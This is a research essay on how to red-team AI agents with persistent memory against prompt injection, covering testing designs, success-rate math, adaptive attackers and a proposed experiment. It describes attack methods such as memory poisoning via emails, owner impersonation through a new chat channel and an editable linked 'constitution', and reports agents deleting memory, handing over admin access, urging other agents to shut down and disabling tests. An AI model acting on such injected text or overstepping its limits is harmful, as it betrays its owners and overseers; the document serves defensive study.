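A red-team exercise in which one agent remembers every attack can show roughly what an attacker would achieve by returning to that agent repeatedly, but the result depends on how closely the testers copy the pace and variety of a real campaign. The exercise is a poor guide to what an attacker would achieve by trying a thousand agents once each, because none of those agents has an earlier attempt to remember.

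### Three ways to run the exercise

Testers can use a fresh agent for every attempt and still test its memory. Das and colleagues did this while tuning the hostile emails for their email assistant. In each of up to 40 rounds, a language model wrote eight variants of an email and software tried each one in a fresh environment. The assistant could therefore face 320 variants without remembering any earlier one. Its memory still worked within each attempt, because the attack succeeded only if the assistant stored the hostile text and acted on it in a later session.

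Testers can also plant the hostile memory in advance, as Gadgil and colleagues did by hand. Part of *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same, starting each test with a malicious rule or a false fact already in the agent's memory. This gives testers plenty of cases to study, but it doesn't measure how likely an attacker's text is to get into memory. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes that step, with attacks that first hide text in emails, code comments or product descriptions for the agent to store, and later try to exploit what it stored.

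In the continuous approach, one agent keeps its history throughout the exercise. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues) tested eight agent designs this way, mixing attacks with ordinary research questions in one conversation "with no resets". All eight designs ran on the same model, yet the average rate of security breaks ranged from 29% to 51%. When the researchers removed persistent memory from two designs, breaks from two kinds of attack fell by up to 35%. But each run ended at the first break, so the study can't show whether one success made the next easier.

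Some methods fall between these. Wang and colleagues let an agent's memory carry over through four unrelated sessions but tested separate copies of it along the way, so no test could affect the next. With each of two models, 8 of 120 memories lost the planted rule over those sessions, and none gained it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method that tries each attack on many different conversation histories, none of which the attacker knows in advance. For Dana's firm, that would mean testing the same hostile letter on assistants with many different histories.

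### The chance of at least one success

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

This suits an attacker who repeats the same attack on an agent that the testers reset each time. If the agent remembers, the chance can change from one attempt to the next:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

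Here $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In every row, the first attempt has a 10% chance of success.

| Chance of success on later attempts | After 3 attempts | After 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| Halves after each failure | 17% | 18% | 19% |
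| Rises by 5 points after each failure | 39% | 68% | 98% |

A tester who attacked each of many fresh assistants once would measure a 10% success rate in all three cases. If the chance of success halves with each letter, the thief's total chance never passes 19%, however many letters the thief sends.

Even strong learned suspicion may not stop a persistent attacker. In Han's tests, the breach rate was 40.0% with no memory and 6.2% with a refusal in memory. If the first rate applied to an attacker's first attempt and the second to every later one, the attacker would have about a 66% chance of at least one breach in ten attempts. If the rate stayed at 40.0%, the chance would be over 99%. This calculation assumes that further refusals would not lower the rate again, which Han did not test.

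The formula covers only the first success. Later results may depend on whether memory records that success as an example to follow or as a mistake. Tests that stop at the first breach, as in *Agent-Fence*, can't show this later effect.

### Reading published figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards, its success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. VentureBeat says the card separates results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. That list doesn't include whether the agent remembered earlier attempts, and the number of attempts alone doesn't show whether it did.

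With a constant 17.8% chance of success per attempt, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth of the 200 attempts. The actual rise was slower, which could mean that the agent became harder to attack, but the same pattern can appear without any learning if some test cases are much easier than others.

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success in half the cases and no chance in the other half. The average chance on the first attempt is 10%. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 45% of cases, compared with the 65% that the simple formula gives for a 10% chance per attempt. By the tenth attempt, most of the cases still unbroken are ones where the attack cannot succeed, so the success rate among them is only 2.4%. A tester could easily mistake that fall for the agent learning to resist attacks.

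More generally, if $p$ varies between cases and $\bar{p}$ is its average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \leq 1-(1-\bar{p})^k.$$

The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit when the chance differs between cases but stays constant within each one. A total above that limit means the chance rose within at least some cases, which can happen if the agent becomes more compliant or the attacker improves.

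Low success rates for attacks that never change can also mislead. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition. The paper then shows that attackers who adapt can still defeat some models that look safe on such tests.

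### Attackers learn too

An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to improve the next. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, shows how much this can change the outcome. The researchers tried an existing injection on each of 1,024 tasks, then revised it until it worked or they had made 64 attempts. The table covers six of the seven agents. The middle column shows the simple formula applied to the first attempt's success rate.

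| Agent's model | Original injection | Formula for 64 attempts | Measured with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |

First-attempt results rank some models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but adapted injections succeeded against it more than twice as often. Sonnet 5's result is well below the one the formula gives, probably because a few tasks were easy and many were very hard. For the other five models, the result is above the upper limit for a constant chance of success, so revising the attacks helped.

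The attacker's goal also mattered. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 8% when they had to change something in the application. Forwarding Dana's invoices is closer to changing something in the application.

Feedback does not always help an attacker. In the early tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model had ten turns to get a harmful request past a model's safety training and a separate monitor. After each turn, it learned whether it had got past either of them. The researchers ran 100 requests 20 times each, then calculated how the attacker would have done by repeating its first turn. Repeating the first turn would have done better at every number of turns from two to ten. One possible reason is that having a failed attempt in its context made the attacker more likely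 to try the same kind of attack again.

The more recent attacker built by Kurakin and colleagues made much better use of its experience. It has 16 agents, in eight teams, that share notes and their best results and can together make up to 320 attempts on a case. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash and started every case without stored lessons, the target resisted the first 150 attempts in 35% of the 100 cases. When the attacker could carry lessons from successful attacks into later cases, that fell to 5%.

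The target kept no memory between attempts. The researchers scored only its next turn after it read the hostile text, so the fall from 35% to 5% came entirely from the attacker's memory. The cases followed a common pattern, which probably made it easy to reuse lessons from one in another. An attacker targeting a varied set of real firms might gain less from reusing lessons.

The same target also resisted much less often when the attacker was stronger. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 79% of cases when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the attacker, but in only 31% when Gemini 4 Argon was. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target, resisted 150 attempts by a copy of itself in 87% of cases and all 320 in 66%.

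These rates probably overstate the risk to a firm like Dana's. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and the researchers switched off the Gemini models' outside defences. In a separate test on AgentDojo, with those defences on, a different version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 attempts. An older attack succeeded in 2 of 80.

Attackers can also practise where the target won't remember it. Das and colleagues point out that an attacker can build a copy of a public system and test attacks on it. A thief could fail 300 times against a copy of Dana's assistant and then send the firm one polished letter, and the real assistant would have no failed attempts to learn from. But the thief could not copy the assistant's private memory, so an attack that worked on the copy might still fail on the original.

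### Two weeks of attacks on agents that remember

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous exercise on a larger scale, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built on OpenClaw. The agents Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents kept long-term notes and daily logs, and could edit any of their memory files, including their instructions.

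The team set out to find which failures were possible and did not estimate how often they occur. It also had no matching agents without memory for comparison. The study can therefore show how resistance or compliance built up in particular cases, but not how much memory changed the success rate.

Ash became suspicious of a researcher who kept asking for sensitive information about other people. It refused to deal with the researcher further and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and still refused.

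The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Although Ash had persistent memory, it could not access the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person from the new channel, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory files, changed its name and handed over administrative access. A tester who used only the first channel would have concluded that the defence worked, but a real attacker could easily open a new one.

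Suspicion spread further in another case, where a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us". Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with that person's requests about files.

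This is a clear example of one agent's experience changing what another agent says it will do. But a promise is weaker evidence than a later refusal, and the new rule would also block an honest request from the same researcher.

Both agents also resisted an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Doug mentioned in his reply that the email might be a test, and Mira listed "a legitimate test from the lab" among the explanations. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account that the sender said was stolen, so if the story had been true, the thief would have answered. The exercise also had no version of the agents without memory for comparison, so it can't show whether earlier attacks had led them to suspect a test.

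Ash also gave in to more demands over time. It had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one complained. Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected that and kept demanding more. Over more than an hour, Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory, showed what it had removed, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users. Each concession gave the researcher something new to call inadequate or dishonest.

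The pressure worked only up to a point, since Ash refused to delete its whole memory file. When Chris told Ash that it could stay, Ash immediately agreed. This was mostly one long conversation, so it shows compliance growing within a context more than it shows an effect of persistent memory.

Persistent memory mattered more in another attack on Ash. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added special days with rules for how agents should behave, then reminded Ash to check the constitution. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server when asked to enforce a list of banned members. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

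The attacker had to write to Ash's memory only once. After that, they could change Ash's instructions without altering the memory file, so anyone checking the file each day would have seen the same harmless-looking link.

Many attacks produced no visible build-up in either direction. One agent consistently refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake administrator commands. In another case, it was the attackers who learned. Several researchers tried to pose as an agent's owner and failed before one found the private-channel method. After the two weeks, another researcher used that method to make Ash send a defamatory message to its contacts.

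### How accumulated context can mislead

Carry-over is the effect of an earlier trial on the result of a later one. In a red-team exercise, it can make an agent look safer or less safe than it would be in ordinary use.

One cause is the frequency of attacks. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty people tried to break six agents in two weeks, and Ash features in at least seven of the eleven main case studies. Few agents in ordinary use would face so many attacks so quickly. If an agent retrieves three memories before each task, all three might be of attacks after such an exercise. An assistant that had met one attack in six months would more likely retrieve memories of ordinary work. Frequent attacks could also lead the agent to suspect a test, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

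Testers also repeat themselves. Doug recognised a sequence that one researcher had used on both agents: friendly conversation about research, then requests to list files, then a request to move one. A warning about that sequence might help an agent do well in the exercise by recognising the same researcher's approach, but do nothing to protect it from a thief who uses a different one.

Damage from earlier trials can also affect later ones. Early in the study, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it wiped its local email setup, which Chris had to reinstall. Without the reinstall, every later attack by email would have failed, even though Ash's judgement had not improved. Similarly, the repeated install attack in Gadgil and colleagues' tests usually failed in two models because the library was already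 there.

Damage can also make an agent look weaker. When Ash deleted its memory files, it lost any warnings they contained. The next researcher to attack it would have been testing an agent that another tester had already disabled.

### What resets would hide

Resetting the agent removes these problems, but it can also remove the effect of the attack. If the testers had reset Ash after it saved the link to the constitution, they would have recorded only a polite conversation about server rules. A tester who reset Das and colleagues' email assistant right after it read the hostile message would have missed attacks that still worked 100 sessions later. To catch such attacks, testers have to include in each attempt the later sessions in which the stored text could take effect.

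Yang and colleagues' benchmark resets the agent between attacks without cutting any attack short. Each run can start with empty memory, but it continues for as many as 59 more tasks after its single attack.

A red-team exercise with memory switched off would still miss how one attack affects the next, because an agent that starts afresh each time has no past for an attacker to exploit. Haiku 4.5 seems to have treated its own key-printing file as a precedent when the same attack was repeated. A researcher used a careless post by Ash to pressure Ash for an hour.

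A thief who keeps trying would also face an agent that remembers. If Dana's assistant learns from Monday's letter, Tuesday's letter has a different chance of success, and a test that wipes the assistant's memory between the two gets that chance wrong. For this kind of attacker, carry-over between attempts is part of what the exercise should measure.

Real attackers reuse their wording too, as in the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, so the objection about testers' style is also weaker than it seems. An agent that learns to recognise a common template has learned something useful, as long as the testers used templates that criminals use.

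### Matching the exercise to the campaign

Resetting an agent's memory between attempts suits a test that simulates a broad campaign, in which the attacker tries each agent only once. For example, if a thief sends one letter to the AI assistant at each of 1,000 firms, and each letter has a 1% chance of working (both numbers are invented), the thief can expect to succeed at about ten firms and is almost certain to succeed at one or more. Memory makes no difference here because no assistant has received an earlier letter from the thief.

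Suppose a tester sends all 1,000 letters to a single assistant that remembers, and the chance of success halves after every failure. The chance of any success would be only about 2%. That figure might be accurate for a thief who attacks only that assistant, but it would badly mislead an insurer who covers all 1,000 firms.

A fresh agent for this purpose should still have memories of ordinary work, since that work can make an agent more or less cautious. Testers could restore each copy to the same state, saved after some weeks of normal use, or vary the histories as Google does. To simulate a thief who rehearses on a private copy and then attacks once, testers could use the same approach but should also be free to rehearse first.

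Keeping the agent's memory between attempts suits a test of repeated attacks on one agent. Resetting it could make the estimated risk too high or too low. For the ten letters in the earlier table, a tester who reset the assistant each time would calculate a 65% chance of at least one success, when the true figure could be 19% or 98%.

To keep the exercise close to a real campaign, testers would have to space out the attacks, fill the gaps with ordinary mail and try more than one channel. They should also repair only the damage that the owner would have noticed and repaired. Chris noticed that Ash had lost its email and fixed the problem, but a firm might never notice a changed line in a memory file. If testers cleaned up that line between attempts, they would be undoing an attack that had already worked.

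## What experiment would separate adaptation to attackers from adaptation to testers?

Researchers would copy one agent several times, give each copy a different history, and then send every copy the same new messages. Some histories would contain attacks, some signs of a test, some both, and some neither. Earlier studies have used most parts of this design, but separately and usually for other purposes.

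### One agent, five histories

Suppose a tester sets up a simulated version of Dana's firm with a newly installed assistant, saves its complete state and makes five copies. One copy gets no history. The other four each work through five daily sessions.

| Branch | Supplier letters | Email from a security company |
|---|---|---|
| No history | None | None |
| Ordinary week | Five honest letters | Renewal of a software licence |
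| Attacks | Five hostile letters | Renewal of a software licence |
| Attacks with signs of a test | The same five hostile letters | Notice of a security exercise that month |
| Signs of a test only | Five honest letters | Notice of a security exercise that month |

Both emails come from the same company and are the same length, so the branches differ only in whether the assistant has reason to expect a test. The notice must not contain advice such as "watch for hidden instructions", because that would warn the assistant as well as reveal the test.

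The last four branches cover every combination of attacks and signs of a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next hostile letter succeeds 40% of the time after the ordinary week, 20% after the attacks, 10% after the attacks with signs of a test, and 38% after the signs alone. The attacks would have lowered the rate by 20 percentage points without any sign of a test. Adding the signs would have lowered it by another 10 points after the attacks, but by only 2 points without them.

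Copying an agent takes little time. In *RippleCP* (2026), saving a coding agent's state took about four seconds on average and restoring it about ten. Outside services are harder to copy. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that can split an agent's state into separate branches, but it can split a remote service's state only if that service supports branching. If all five assistants shared one live mailbox, each could find the others' mail, so the tester needs a separate simulated mailbox for each.

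Identical copies can still behave differently because a model's output is partly random. *RippleCP* could not control that randomness, so it repeated unstable comparisons. The tester here would also need to run each branch many times.

### Four probes for every branch

After the five sessions, the tester copies each assistant four more times and gives each copy one probe:

- **Repeated attack:** a sixth letter with the same kind of hidden instruction.
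- **New attack:** hidden text in a calendar invitation that tells the assistant to change an employee's bank details.
- **Honest lookalike:** the accountant's request for copies of the month's invoices.
- **Ordinary task:** Dana's request to send one invoice to a customer.

Separate copies prevent carry-over from one probe to the next. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) likewise starts every probe from the same frozen memory. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), probes also write nothing back to the simulated world or to the memory of the simulated user. Keeping probes out of the simulated user's memory matters if a language model plays Dana, because the model might otherwise remember an earlier probe and phrase the next request differently.

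Liang and colleagues froze memory by removing the memory tool before testing, which isolates the effect of existing notes but also changes the agent. The tester could instead let the assistant write as usual to a copy of its memory, then discard the copy afterwards.

The tester should record the assistant's first action as well as the final result. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) separately examines whether a memory changes the first action it can affect, whether the change persists, and whether the agent later recovers. It also varies when the memory appears. Varying the timing here would show whether a warning still helps if the assistant finds it only after opening the letter.

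### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions relative to the branch with the ordinary week.

| Explanation | Repeated attack | New attack | Honest lookalike | Ordinary task | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned suspicion | Succeeds less | Succeeds less, if the lesson is broad enough | Little change | No change | Both branches with attacks |
| General refusal | Succeeds less | Succeeds less | More refusals | Perhaps more refusals | Both branches with attacks |
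| Precedent | Succeeds less after refusals, more after successes | Little change | More refusals after refusals, fewer after successes | No change | Both branches with attacks, depending on the first five outcomes |
| Poisoning | Succeeds more | Little change, unless the planted rule fits | Completed, perhaps with a copy to the attacker | Completed, perhaps with a copy to the attacker | Both branches with attacks, where the agent stored the rule |
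| Test recognition | Changes in either direction | Probably changes in the same direction | May change | Little change if the task looks ordinary | Both branches with signs of a test |

An honest request that resembles an attack tests whether the assistant has learned to recognize suspicious requests or simply refuses more often. A new attack helps test whether the assistant is suspicious or is copying earlier refusals, but it can't distinguish the two if the assistant has learned to suspect only the kinds of attack it has already seen.

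Five attacks in a week may suggest a test even without the notice, which makes test recognition hard to isolate. Adding a sixth branch with the same attacks and an email from a customer who lost money to someone holding a copied invoice would help. If the assistant had been resisting because it expected a grade, evidence of a real thief should weaken its resistance. If it had learned to distrust such letters, it should resist at least as firmly. The tester can also ask separate copies whether they think they are in a test, but should not ask the copies that face the probes.

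If half the assistants stored a warning and half stored the attacker's rule, the overall success rate might not change because the two effects could cancel out. Sorting the runs by what the assistants had stored would reveal the split but, as in Leong's tests, would not prove that the entries caused the behavior.

### Deleting and transplanting memories

A tester can check whether memory causes a behavior by changing the memory directly. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) did this with agents that had spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes. One agent had learned to make extra building blocks by throwing a rock. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its memory, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, the most that the starting blocks allow. Its scores on three other goals did not change.

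The tester could likewise delete only the notes that mention a test. If the assistant that had seen signs of a test then behaved like the one that had met the same attacks without those signs, the deleted notes would explain the earlier difference between them. The tester would also have to remove the test notice from the mailbox, or the assistant could read it again.

Another copy of the agent should have an unrelated note of the same length deleted, because any disturbance to memory might change behavior. For example, in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), changing robots' memories affected some outcomes, but replacing a memory with one that stated a different fact had no clear extra effect compared with replacing it with one that stated the same fact.

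Transplanting the memory into another copy of the assistant tests whether the memory alone can produce the behavior. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) split runs into copies that kept their memory, lost it, or received a memory of matching length from another task. Success fell by 14.1 points with a blank memory and by 11.5 with the memory from another task. For Dana's firm, the tester would move the memory from the attacked assistant into the copy with no history. If that copy became resistant too, the memory would be responsible. If not, the cause might be something else left in the workspace, like the library that was already installed in the tests by Gadgil and colleagues.

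According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), editing an agent's history while holding its surroundings fixed, as the transplant does, measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. The original branches can measure the total effect, which includes changes to files and mail, but only if the tester splits them before the first attack. The paper also proposes keeping a text identical while changing its stated source. It cites an experiment in which moving the same wrong claims between sources shifted models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 points, so a transplanted note should keep its original source label.

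All branches also need histories of similar length, as in the length-matched control by Zhao and colleagues. The lengths must match when the agent writes its notes as well as at the final probe, because existing text can affect what an agent writes. Liang and colleagues put a harmless user profile in memory before the agent wrote its note about skipping confirmation. As the profile grew to about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, because fewer of its notes stated a standing rule. Notes that did state one remained about as harmful.

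A search for the relevant notes may miss some of memory's influence. In tests with hostile text inside images, Wang and colleagues moved only the agent's own memory into a fresh workspace. The agent still followed the attacker's preference in six cases where the checkers had found no complete stored rule. The checkers may have missed a trace, or the influence may have reached the agent another way. A few of these cases may also have happened by chance, since 2.5% of agents that saw a clean image made the same choice.

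### Separating storage from retrieval

Suppose one assistant keeps every letter and searches by topic, while another keeps only recent letters and reads the latest ones. If the first resists attacks better, it might be because it stored more or because it searched by topic.

Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, separated the effects of storage and retrieval by testing every storage rule with every retrieval rule on the same 300 streams of facts. Each stream had ten facts and two later questions, and the limited memories could hold five facts. Full storage with topic search beat limited storage with recency search by 68.7 percentage points. With limited storage in both cases, topic search beat recency search by only 15.5 points. The other 53.2 points came from access to facts that the limited memory had thrown away.

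The tester could do the same with Dana's assistant by combining two storage rules (keep full records or short lessons) with two retrieval rules (load recent entries or search by topic). Neither retrieval rule can recover a warning that the assistant didn't store.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to find where a memory fails. It compares an agent that searches its own memory with one given the relevant stored entries and one given the relevant parts of the original history. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the assistant resists the sixth letter 50% of the time with its own search, 70% when the tester supplies the stored warning, and 90% when the tester supplies the original records. Retrieval failures would then account for 20 points of lost resistance and storage failures for another 20. In the remaining 10% of cases, the assistant had the evidence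 but did not act on it.

Zhu and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence of which stage probably failed, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributed. Attacks complicate this because the original records contain the hostile instructions and could trigger the attack again.

A tester can isolate how a model uses memory by putting an entry directly into the model's context. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) did this with seven models and seven memory conditions, one of which added only a general warning that memory might be distorted. If such a warning protected Dana's assistant as well as its own note did, the protection would not depend on anything specific the assistant had learned about the letters.

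It also matters whether the agent remembers who made a request. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that many memory systems recalled current facts better than where facts came from. An assistant that remembers only that "someone wanted invoice copies" may not be able to tell whether the thief or the accountant asked for them.

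### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose the true attack success rates in two branches are $p_1 = 10\%$ and $p_2 = 20\%$. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists (the 5% level). With $\bar{p}$ as the average of the two rates, the number of independent runs per branch is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 200.$$

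Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. In Han's tests, a remembered refusal lowered the breach rate from 40% to about 6%, and 24 runs per branch would usually detect a drop that large. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% would take nearly 700 runs per branch. An experiment needs four branches to test whether signs of a test have a larger effect after attacks than without them. At similar breach rates, it would take about 400 runs per branch to detect a 10-point difference between the effect after attacks and the effect without them.

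Ten runs leave a great deal of uncertainty even when every attack fails. With no successes in $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

If no attack succeeds in ten runs, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 28%. An agent with a true rate of 28% would resist ten attacks in a row about 4% of the time. The zeros that Gadgil and colleagues recorded for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 therefore don't show that the risk is close to zero. With no successes in 200 runs, the upper limit would be about 2%.

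These calculations require independent runs. Results from sending 200 letters to copies of one attacked assistant would not be independent, because every copy would share the same notes. If the assistant happened to write an unusually good warning, that warning would improve all 200 results.

Liang and colleagues note this problem in their own experiment, where each set of 600 test sessions came from only six notes. A common correction divides the number of sessions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of sessions per note and $\rho$ measures how similar results from the same note are. With 100 sessions per note and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, the 600 sessions provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Opus 4.8 disabled the correct test in 8% of cases after five ordinary sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Differences among a few notes could explain some of the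 variation in these rates.

The tester should therefore create 200 separate simulated firms, each with different letters and staff, and run all five branches in each. The tester can copy each history for use in all four probes, but should keep results from the same firm together when estimating uncertainty. Huang did the equivalent by resampling whole streams instead of single questions. The basic experiment would take 4,000 sessions to build the histories and 4,000 to run the probes, not counting any deletions or transplants.

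### What the design cannot settle

The assistant might recognise a test without writing or reasoning about it. If it did so afresh from each hostile letter, deleting its notes would not change its behaviour, and the notice of a security exercise might not either. The results would look the same as if it had learned suspicion or simply had a habit of resisting such letters. Measuring the model's internal activity might help distinguish these explanations, but current methods are unreliable.

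Every branch is also part of a simulation, so even the ordinary week may look like a test to the assistant. The sabotage scenarios from Souly and colleagues showed that a realistic environment may not prevent this. The experiment can measure the effect of extra signs of a test, but it can't show how an assistant would behave if it had no suspicion of being tested.

The letters are the same in every branch, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out an attacker who learns from failures. Testing that attacker would require letting the letters change, and the branches would then differ in both the attacks and the assistant's memory.

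The experiment needs many more sessions if attacks are rare. If the five hostile letters arrived one a month, with 20 working sessions a month, every history would need 100 sessions instead of five. The four branches with a history would take 80,000 sessions across 200 firms. Skipping the ordinary sessions by moving the simulated calendar forward would remove the routine entries that compete with an old warning.
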